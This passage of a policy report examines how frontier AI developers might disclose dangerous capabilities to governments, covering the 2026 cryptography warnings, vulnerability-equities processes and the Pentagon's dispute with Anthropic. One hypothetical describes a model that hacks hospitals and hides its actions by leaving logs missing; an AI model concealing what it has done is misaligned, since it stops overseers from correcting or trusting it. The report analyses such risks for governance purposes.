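| Coordinator | The full report, with the working attacks available to inspect at the developer's offices | 4 March | Judge the urgency and decide who else to tell |
| CISA, as leader of the working group | Test results, methods and access to the model | 6 March | Repeat the tests and plan the defence, but not attack anyone |
| Embedded assessor | The developer's test records and the list of recipients | 6 March | Check the report against the records and publish a conclusion in June |
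| Makers of the hospital software | The flaws in their own products, with proof | From 10 March, most serious first | Write and test patches |
| Other frontier developers | Notice of the capability and the safeguards that worked | Early April | Test and protect their own models |
| Hospitals | The patch, its urgency, and what to disconnect if they can't install it | As each patch is ready | Protect their systems |
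| The public | What the model can do and who has checked | Once the worst flaws have patches, and before release | Anything |

The coordinator tells the software makers early because their work takes longest, and tells hospitals later because most of them can do little before a patch exists. But if someone were to steal the model's weights in March, the coordinator should warn the hospitals at once so they could disconnect their most exposed equipment.

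Kolt and colleagues would give other developers more information than the table lists, including the test results. The table leaves the results out because a careless rival could use them as a guide to reproducing the capability. Their rule that only contributors receive information doesn't solve this, since a company can file reports and still be careless. Rivals would learn even from the bare notice that the capability is achievable.

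The limits in the last column would need legal force. O'Brien and colleagues suggest written agreements like those the Department of Homeland Security already uses. A recipient would promise to use the information only for agreed purposes, keep it secure and report any breach. Such an agreement would probably restrain a software company, because the developer could sue it. The developer would probably find it much harder to discover that an intelligence agency had broken its agreement.

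The timetable also works only if the patches are ready. If half the hospitals were still exposed in June, the timetable would not stop the developer from releasing the model on schedule. The developer could agree in March to wait until hospitals had had the patches for a month, but it would have to promise this before knowing how long the repairs would take.

### Leaks, gaps and the coordinator's power

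Telling more recipients leads to more leaks. Giving each recipient only part of the report limits the damage from each leak, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but people can put the parts back together. If twenty software makers received unusually good reports from the same developer in one week, their engineers would need only a few conversations to work out that a much stronger model existed. The toxin study's researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA makers, software companies and officials. That is encouraging, but the group was small, and hospital software alone could involve many more people.

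A more serious problem is who would be responsible for judging the danger as a whole. The imagined model has three dangerous capabilities, so CISA's group would receive the hacking results, the health department's group the virus trial, and the coordinator's own team the missing logs. Each group might reasonably conclude that its part was manageable. But a model that can break into hospitals and also hides what it has done is more dangerous than a model that does only one of these. Only the coordinator, the developer and perhaps an embedded assessor would know enough to notice this. The working groups would therefore need at least a one-page summary of the other findings, even though sharing it would give up some of the secrecy that dividing the report was meant to provide.

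Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous to share, and experts disagree about this. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who worked on the toxin study, told a National Academies workshop that the field needed "more formal norms" for drawing that line. Without them, each new finding could restart the same argument. The toxin team had time for a long argument because the patches were already in place. If the defenders had been waiting for the outcome, they would have been exposed in the meantime.

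The coordinator is in practice the first recipient, since it sees the whole report before almost anyone else outside the company. The other recipients also depend on its judgement, so it has to pass all five tests of a recipient itself. Housing it in CISA would mean telling the government first, with a better system for passing the news on, while housing it in a body like CERT/CC would mean telling an independent organisation first. Dividing the report settles what a hospital or a software maker should receive, but people who distrust the government or the monitors will have the same objections to a coordinator run by them.

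O'Brien and colleagues reduce this power by describing their system as a minimum, so a developer could still contact a software maker or the health department directly. It could even distribute the parts itself, without a coordinator, much as Microsoft did. That is quicker and creates no central store of secrets, but it lets the developer decide whom to leave out, and the developer may prefer to exclude whoever is most likely to ask for a delay.

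Workload is another weak point. A 15-person coordinating office could probably handle capability reports from the five to ten companies expected to send most of them, but judging by the backlog from Project Glasswing, it could not also process all the flaws that one capable model finds. It would have to leave the flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse or to the developers, and concentrate on the capability.

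A law could also set the default recipients for each kind of danger. For a hacking capability, the lead agency and an independent monitor might automatically receive a short notice on the day the coordinator gets the full report. The coordinator could still withhold the details, but it couldn't suppress the report without at least two other bodies knowing it existed.

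## The encryption weaknesses reported to the US government in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when each discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on every day. Both companies told the US government before the public knew. This is the clearest test so far of telling a government first. When Anthropic broke HAWK in July, it could warn the designers and then publish everything because nobody used the scheme. This time the cryptography was already in use, and publishing a full account could have helped attackers break it.

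The two companies described the findings in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so software makers can't patch them, and users have to replace the affected algorithms. The recommended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. NIST has published standards for it, which the companies say rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses.

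### Anthropic's separate work on lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers that many people confused with these findings. The papers are about lattice cryptography, on which NIST's main post-quantum standards depend. Their attack would need a quantum computer and works on "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns allow shorter keys.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack would take astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use. It doesn't improve any known attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, adds that the effect appears only at impractically large key sizes. Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's systems, though it said the results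 lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed this work to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing it. Outside cryptographers have since judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

The companies have published no paper on the weaknesses they reported privately and have named no algorithm. They say only that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. Even a specialist could confuse the private reports with the lattice papers. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026), who has nearly three decades of experience in the field, discussed the lattice result and then presented the official warning that followed it as a call to prepare for quantum computers, although the warning also mentioned new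 discoveries by AI companies.

### The statements of 2 to 5 December

The first statement came from the NSA, in a notice on 2 December to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include classified and military networks. The agency said that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for the most advanced AI. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA as calling these discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

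The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies had consulted the companies and concluded that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The agencies did not explain how the two messages fit together. Both can be true if an attack still takes too many resources to use but is likely to need fewer in the future.

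| Date | Who spoke | What they told the public | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | National security systems should speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately | What the AI companies had found |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | AI companies have disclosed discoveries, but there is no immediate and widespread threat | Which algorithms are weaker, and by how much |
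| 2 December | Eight technology companies | They support the official guidance, and everyone should move as soon as possible | Any reason beyond the guidance itself |
| 3 December | NIST | It remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and organisations should move faster | Any direct comment on the private findings |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They found the weaknesses with unreleased models and reported them to the government | Their methods and the dates of the discoveries |

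The eight companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) counts Meta as a ninth signatory. The endorsement is two sentences long.

NIST (2026) said it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, takes this to mean the published lattice papers, so NIST's confidence may not be evidence about the private findings. He also notes that NIST promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

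Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Because they refuse to give exact dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

Telling the government produced a coordinated warning. Three agencies and eight large companies gave the same advice on the same day, and the replacement they recommended already existed. A developer could have persuaded other companies to sign a statement but had no authority to issue instructions for military networks.

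### Who knew before the warning

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. By VandeHei's account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

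Some companies outside this circle also received some information. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, told *Fortune* on 1 December that none of the breakthroughs AI companies had announced so far would compromise modern encryption. He said anyone who found such a result would have to share it very carefully with critical parties. The next day he confirmed that Cloudflare had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", according to Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*.

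| Group | What it knew by 2 December | How firmly this is established |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods | Confirmed by both companies |
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | That AI companies had found weaknesses, with enough detail to assess the threat | Confirmed by the agencies, though not how much each one saw |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The companies' progress on the mathematics | Reported by VandeHei |
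| NIST's standards staff | Unclear | NIST has commented only on research "reported by Anthropic" |
| Cloudflare | The contents of a briefing | Confirmed by Prince, without details |
| Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle | Perhaps something similar | Inferred from their endorsement |
| Some academic cryptographers | Some of the details, under a promise of secrecy | Soghoian's understanding |
| Other users and the public | Rumours that an AI company had broken the encryption behind online banking | Reported by Nolan |

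If the talks began in the summer, at least ten weeks passed before the public warning. The weaknesses may have come up after the talks began, so the government may have kept them secret for a shorter time.

Any delay does harm that a delay in patching software doesn't, because someone can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, once a good enough attack is available. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti calls this a real problem for information that has to stay secret for a long time, such as medical and financial records. A hospital that upgrades its encryption in December can't protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded in October.

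### Which algorithm was it?

Since nobody would name the weak algorithms, outsiders searched the official guidance for hints. Alongside its notice, the NSA had told operators to look for several older methods that it doesn't approve for national security systems. These included the signature method EdDSA and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521.

Elliptic curves help two devices agree on a secret key and help a browser confirm a website's identity. The method starts from a public point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. Anyone can see the result, but recovering the secret number is extremely hard. The best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps on P-256, a very common curve, and about 2^192 on P-384.

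Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, inferred from the NSA's list that the companies may have found an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Contrary to its earlier advice, the NSA now accepts a widely available method that combines an older curve with a post-quantum algorithm, and Valsorda saw this as another sign. An attacker would have to break both parts, so the combination is safe even if the curve is weak. Valsorda took the change to mean the NSA was in a great hurry.

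Schneier, a well-known security expert, first read the guidance in a similar way. He later added that a reliable source had told him someone had broken P-256, though he didn't know the details. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when any attack takes fewer steps than the scheme was designed to require. If an attack on P-256 took 2^100 steps instead of 2^128, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, but few cryptographers would recommend P-256 for new products. If the attack took 2^70 steps, the same machine would need about 20 minutes.

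*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince gave broader advice, telling organisations to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the other main method in older systems, was at risk. But the NSA had suggested large RSA keys in its guidance as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA never described the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. P-256 is therefore the best public guess, but apart from Schneier's unnamed source, the evidence for it is indirect.

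This guessing shows why it is hard to give people a useful warning while keeping the finding secret. Operators with thousands of devices need to know which to replace first. A list that helps them decide also shows attackers where to look, and attackers can read the speculation on blogs too. The NSA published its list without an explanation, which gave both groups a hint but left operators unsure how seriously to take it.

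### Bitcoin, browsers and rushed upgrades

Bitcoin owners use the same kind of cryptography to prove they own their coins. On 3 December, Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 14%, to its lowest level in more than two years, according to Nolan. Anyone who had been briefed privately could have sold before the fall, and the risk of such trading grows with the number of people a government or developer briefs.

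The warning also changed engineering plans. Google and the browser maker Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. The federal deadlines that President Trump set in June are much later. High-value federal systems must change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish.

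The companies that know the most are thus hurrying about three years ahead of the first of those federal deadlines. Other organisations can reasonably treat this as evidence that the danger is serious. But AI companies are unusually attractive targets and have plenty of engineers, so a small bank or hospital doesn't necessarily need to match their pace.

Some experts worried more about haste. Soghoian feared something like the Y2K upgrades without the years of planning and testing, and warned that rushed changes could take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses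 to change algorithms quickly.

The lack of detail mattered little to ordinary users. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy advised them to keep their software up to date, and would have given the same advice whichever algorithm was weak. It mattered more to organisations with old equipment. A hospital might have one scanner that relies on P-256 and another that relies on a large RSA key, but only enough money to replace one this year. It couldn't tell from the public statements alone which to replace.

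So the people at risk learned that they should act, but not what was wrong. This was better than telling them nothing, because a replacement was available and most of them could start installing it without knowing the mathematics. A short confidential notice to equipment makers, naming the affected algorithms, would have helped the hospital more. The agencies may have sent such notices, but Cloudflare is the only outside company that has publicly confirmed being briefed.

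### The reported request to pause

On 3 December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about broken encryption began, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

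Three days later, Reuters gave a fuller account from two unnamed sources. Google had also paused, bringing its research almost to a standstill in November, and Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was considering further rules and had shown them to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
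- The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding.

Reuters couldn't determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Requiring clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control strong encryption.

VandeHei independently reported the request to pause, but couldn't establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed at least part of the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Several news organisations have reported the request from unnamed sources, but no company has publicly confirmed it.

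Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. OpenAI's Sam Altman sounded more willing to defer to officials. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when".

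The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser supports closer coordination with governments and careful disclosure, especially when people need time to protect systems in use. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because users know which cryptographic schemes deserve trust only after many capable people have tried to break them and failed. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

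Soghoian made the second point more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of that lead. This is only a rough guide, because a general lead in AI may not mean the same lead in codebreaking.

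The argument for a pause depends on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A stolen attack would be most dangerous before users had upgraded. That danger could justify pausing for a few weeks while the companies improved their security, but not for the years that a full migration takes, because other researchers would probably find the same weaknesses in the meantime. Goldwasser's case is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry figures and independent experts insisted that controls on research would harm national security.

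The episode could also make developers less willing to report. The companies told the government about a danger, and the government reportedly responded by asking them to stop the work that had revealed it. A developer that expects the same response might delay its next report until it has finished the research, or avoid testing for the capability at all. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which makes a nominally voluntary channel look more like secret regulation.

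### Who checked the official assessment

The public had to rely on government agencies, and on the companies that had made the discoveries, for the assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The nearest thing to a second opinion came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). But the centre is part of an allied government's intelligence service and had learned of the discovery from the NSA.

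As of 9 December, no body independent of both the developers and governments appears to have publicly vouched for the assessment, though someone may have reviewed it in confidence. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has published an assessment, but it covers the lattice papers. Cloudflare's chief executive had received a briefing, but he used it to urge people not to underestimate the problem. The experts who called for calm were mostly judging from public information. METR had staff inside Anthropic from October, but the companies mentioned neither METR nor any other outside reviewer in their statement.

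An independent opinion would have been especially useful because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian says that much of the cryptography community distrusts the agency, and doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws, covers attacks on mathematics. The cryptographers who might have confirmed or corrected the NSA's account were mostly silent. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke.

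Anthropic's handling of its lattice papers suggests a way around this. A few outside cryptographers could have examined the private findings under the same secrecy and published one sentence saying whether they agreed there was no immediate threat. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from that sentence.

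## Whether a government would exploit, bury or punish what it is told

Distrust of the NSA's account of the encryption weaknesses reflects a wider worry about telling any government first. Officials might use a capability for their own attacks, keep the danger secret from the people at risk, or punish the developer that reported it. Each fear needs its own evidence, because a government that keeps software flaws secret may still treat the companies that report them fairly.

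### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

An intelligence agency that learns of an unknown flaw in a browser can use it to break into a foreign official's computer, but only until the browser's maker repairs it. Using the flaw therefore means leaving everyone else exposed. Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

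1. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how disclosure would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the members of the review board vote.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it.
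5. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year. If officials learn that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The board can also warn only selected organisations or limit how agencies use the flaw. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Nobody from outside the government sits on it, and the NSA runs its secretariat.

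Under a charter published in 2017, members consider how many people use the affected product, how badly an attack would hurt them, what spies or police would lose if the flaw were disclosed, and how disclosure would affect relations with companies and allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that nobody has a reliable formula for this judgement. Even Microsoft struggles to find out how many medical devices or bank machines contain a vulnerable piece of code.

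Agencies don't have to submit flaws to the board if they bought them under a confidentiality agreement or if a foreign government shared them under a similar understanding. They only have to report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they left out.

The government has published figures for just one year. It disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten that the board had decided in earlier years to withhold, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 flaws the makers then patched.

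Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws the board reviewed. If that was true of the 29 flaws that were new in 2023, the board withheld about three. But the published document omits the number withheld, and the 90% figure excludes the exempt flaws. Even a few withheld flaws a year can accumulate. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of flaws that a private seller had offered to the US government. Those flaws generally lasted seven years or more before anyone disclosed or accidentally removed them.

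### Heartbleed and the flaws the NSA kept

The public learned of the VEP because of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that researchers revealed in April 2014. It let attackers read a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence added that the intelligence agencies had learned of Heartbleed when everyone else did, and that the government had a process "biased toward" disclosure.

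Officials did not mention that agencies had largely failed to follow that process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, who had advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in those years, and only internally. No public evidence has confirmed Bloomberg's story, so Heartbleed does little to show that the NSA hides serious flaws, but it does show that outsiders have almost no way to check a denial.

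The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone stole the agency's hacking tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. That May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw against computers that still lacked the patch and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The hospitals might have been safe if they had updated promptly, but they would have had years longer to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft at the start.

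Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed that the NSA had also deliberately weakened a NIST cryptography standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, so that it could easily decrypt supposedly secure messages (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). Kostyuk and Landau found that a decade later no credible alternative to NIST had emerged. Losing people's trust may therefore do little to restrain an agency if nobody else can do its job.

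### Would the process cover what a developer reports?

The VEP board reviews flaws found by the government, its contractors or its foreign partners. An AI developer doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. If the developer also tells the software's maker about a flaw, this hardly matters, because the maker can write a patch whatever the board decides. But if the developer tells only the government, under a confidentiality agreement, officials could argue that the flaw is exempt from review.

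Soghoian doubts that the process covers attacks on mathematics. If he is right, it wouldn't apply to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about them, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed upgrade.

The process was also built for individual flaws. A model that can find flaws is more useful to an attacker than any single flaw, because it can keep finding new ones after old ones are patched. Any flaws that federal testers found during their 30 days with a model under Executive Order 14409 would be the government's own discoveries, so the board could vote to keep them secret unless the order's unpublished rules on use forbid it.

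However, the US government doesn't need a capability report to obtain a hacking tool. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A report mainly gives officials a chance to use a new capability before defenders know it exists.

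### China's 48-hour rule

China goes further than the United States by requiring early reports. Since September 2021, companies doing business there have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that exploits it.

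*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC passes the flaws to technical partners to help them protect their customers. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. Cary told The Record that the rule is like making American companies report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and the NSA to become CISA's partners.

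Warnings to the public also became rarer. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery, published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. At least one foreign company that reported flaws in its products told Cary and Del Rosso that it wasn't receiving other people's reports about those products in return.

It is harder to prove that spies have used flaws reported under the rule, and no public case traces one from a company's compulsory report to an attack. Microsoft noticed Chinese hacking groups using more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and called it a "likely" cause, but had less than a year of data. There is more evidence about other channels. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits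 flaws submitted to the government. Leaked files from the contractor i-Soon suggested that a hacking contest was also a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the police ministry, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The intelligence service can therefore get the compulsory reports, and it has exploited flaws from similar sources.

The Chinese government also punished a company for telling the affected party first. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw to the ministry promptly.

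Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that the system could help defenders, because security companies with access to the reports can detect attacks before a patch is ready. But the two researchers advise the United States against copying it, because makers usually patch within days, the government can't defend private networks itself, and a central store of flaws would attract foreign spies.

### Europe's dispute over early reporting

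The European Union faced the same argument when it drafted the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have required manufacturers to tell the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in their product. In October 2023, about fifty security experts objected in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would have access to a running list of unrepaired flaws. They feared that agencies would use the list for spying, that hackers would steal it, and that researchers would be less willing to report flaws to manufacturers. They asked legislators to ban governments from using the reports for surveillance or attack, and to begin the reporting period only after a fix was available.

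Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline when they adopted the law in 2024, but changed what happens after it. A manufacturer sends a brief early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this for security reasons. In rare cases, ENISA also gets only limited details at first. Flaws that researchers find in good faith don't trigger the duty to report, and sending a report doesn't by itself increase a company's legal liability. The law set 11 September 2026 as the start date for reporting.

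The law contains no general ban on using the reports for intelligence work, so the experts failed to get the protection most relevant to fears of state use. But the law requires reports only on flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A capability report may cover hundreds of flaws that no attacker has found, which are worth much more to a spy.

### The review of cryptography papers in the 1980s

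The NSA and American cryptographers once tried a voluntary arrangement. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, a subject previously studied largely within government. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that presenting such work could break arms export law. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, then withdrew it after protests.

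The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked for talks. The American Council on Education convened a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel, which recommended voluntary review in 1981. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. If the author and the agency disagreed, a five-member committee with security clearances would advise them. The NSA would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could still publish regardless of the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought the restraint was unnecessary.

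Many authors sent their papers to the NSA for voluntary review during the following years, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. Others ignored the arrangement. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and the company agreed not to publish it. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, and the government did not prosecute him. Voluntary review faded as the field grew and papers spread more easily.

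The NSA could have made far more objections under this arrangement than it did, which is mildly encouraging about secrecy. But the arrangement had no rule against the agency using what it read, and it depended on authors who wanted to publish and could ignore the NSA's advice. An AI developer may be just as keen as the government to keep a dangerous capability quiet, in which case nobody would be pushing for publication.

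### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most prominent example of the US government punishing a frontier developer began with a dispute over usage limits, not a capability report. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its usage restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use emergency production powers to force it to comply. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the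 company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
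| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | Weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, and he had broken no legal or constitutional limit |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

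The California court found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The court also noted that officials were still discussing using Mythos in sensitive work, which would be odd if they really feared sabotage.

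The appeals court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It had earlier refused to suspend the label while it considered the case and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The request for a rehearing was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

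Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty could justify choosing another supplier, which the court agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't explain why contractors had to stop buying from Anthropic for work unrelated to the military.

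The dispute provides little direct evidence of how a government would treat a capability report. Anthropic did tell officials that its restrictions came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which is the sort of information such a report contains. But Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and objected to the restrictions, not to being told about the dangers.

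Anthropic's dispute with the government does show what the government can do to a developer it is angry with, and how slowly the courts respond. The company waited six months for the California ruling, and the other designation remained in force afterwards. A developer that planned to report a danger and refuse a related government request would have reason to worry.

Anthropic kept talking to the government after the designation, and by early April, only weeks later, it was discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with officials. But this is only one company, and it had good reason to look cooperative while it was in court. A smaller developer that relied more on federal contracts might have kept quiet.

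### The government's answer

Officials can reply that flaws have legitimate uses, such as gathering intelligence on hostile states or investigating serious crimes, and that disclosure can mean losing them. When the government published the 2017 charter, it said it had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" to protect the public, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

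Secrecy can also protect the people at risk, as it does in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. This differs from burying a flaw because the maker knows about it and has a deadline to fix it. Because EternalBlue was kept secret from Microsoft, the company could do nothing about it until the tools had leaked.

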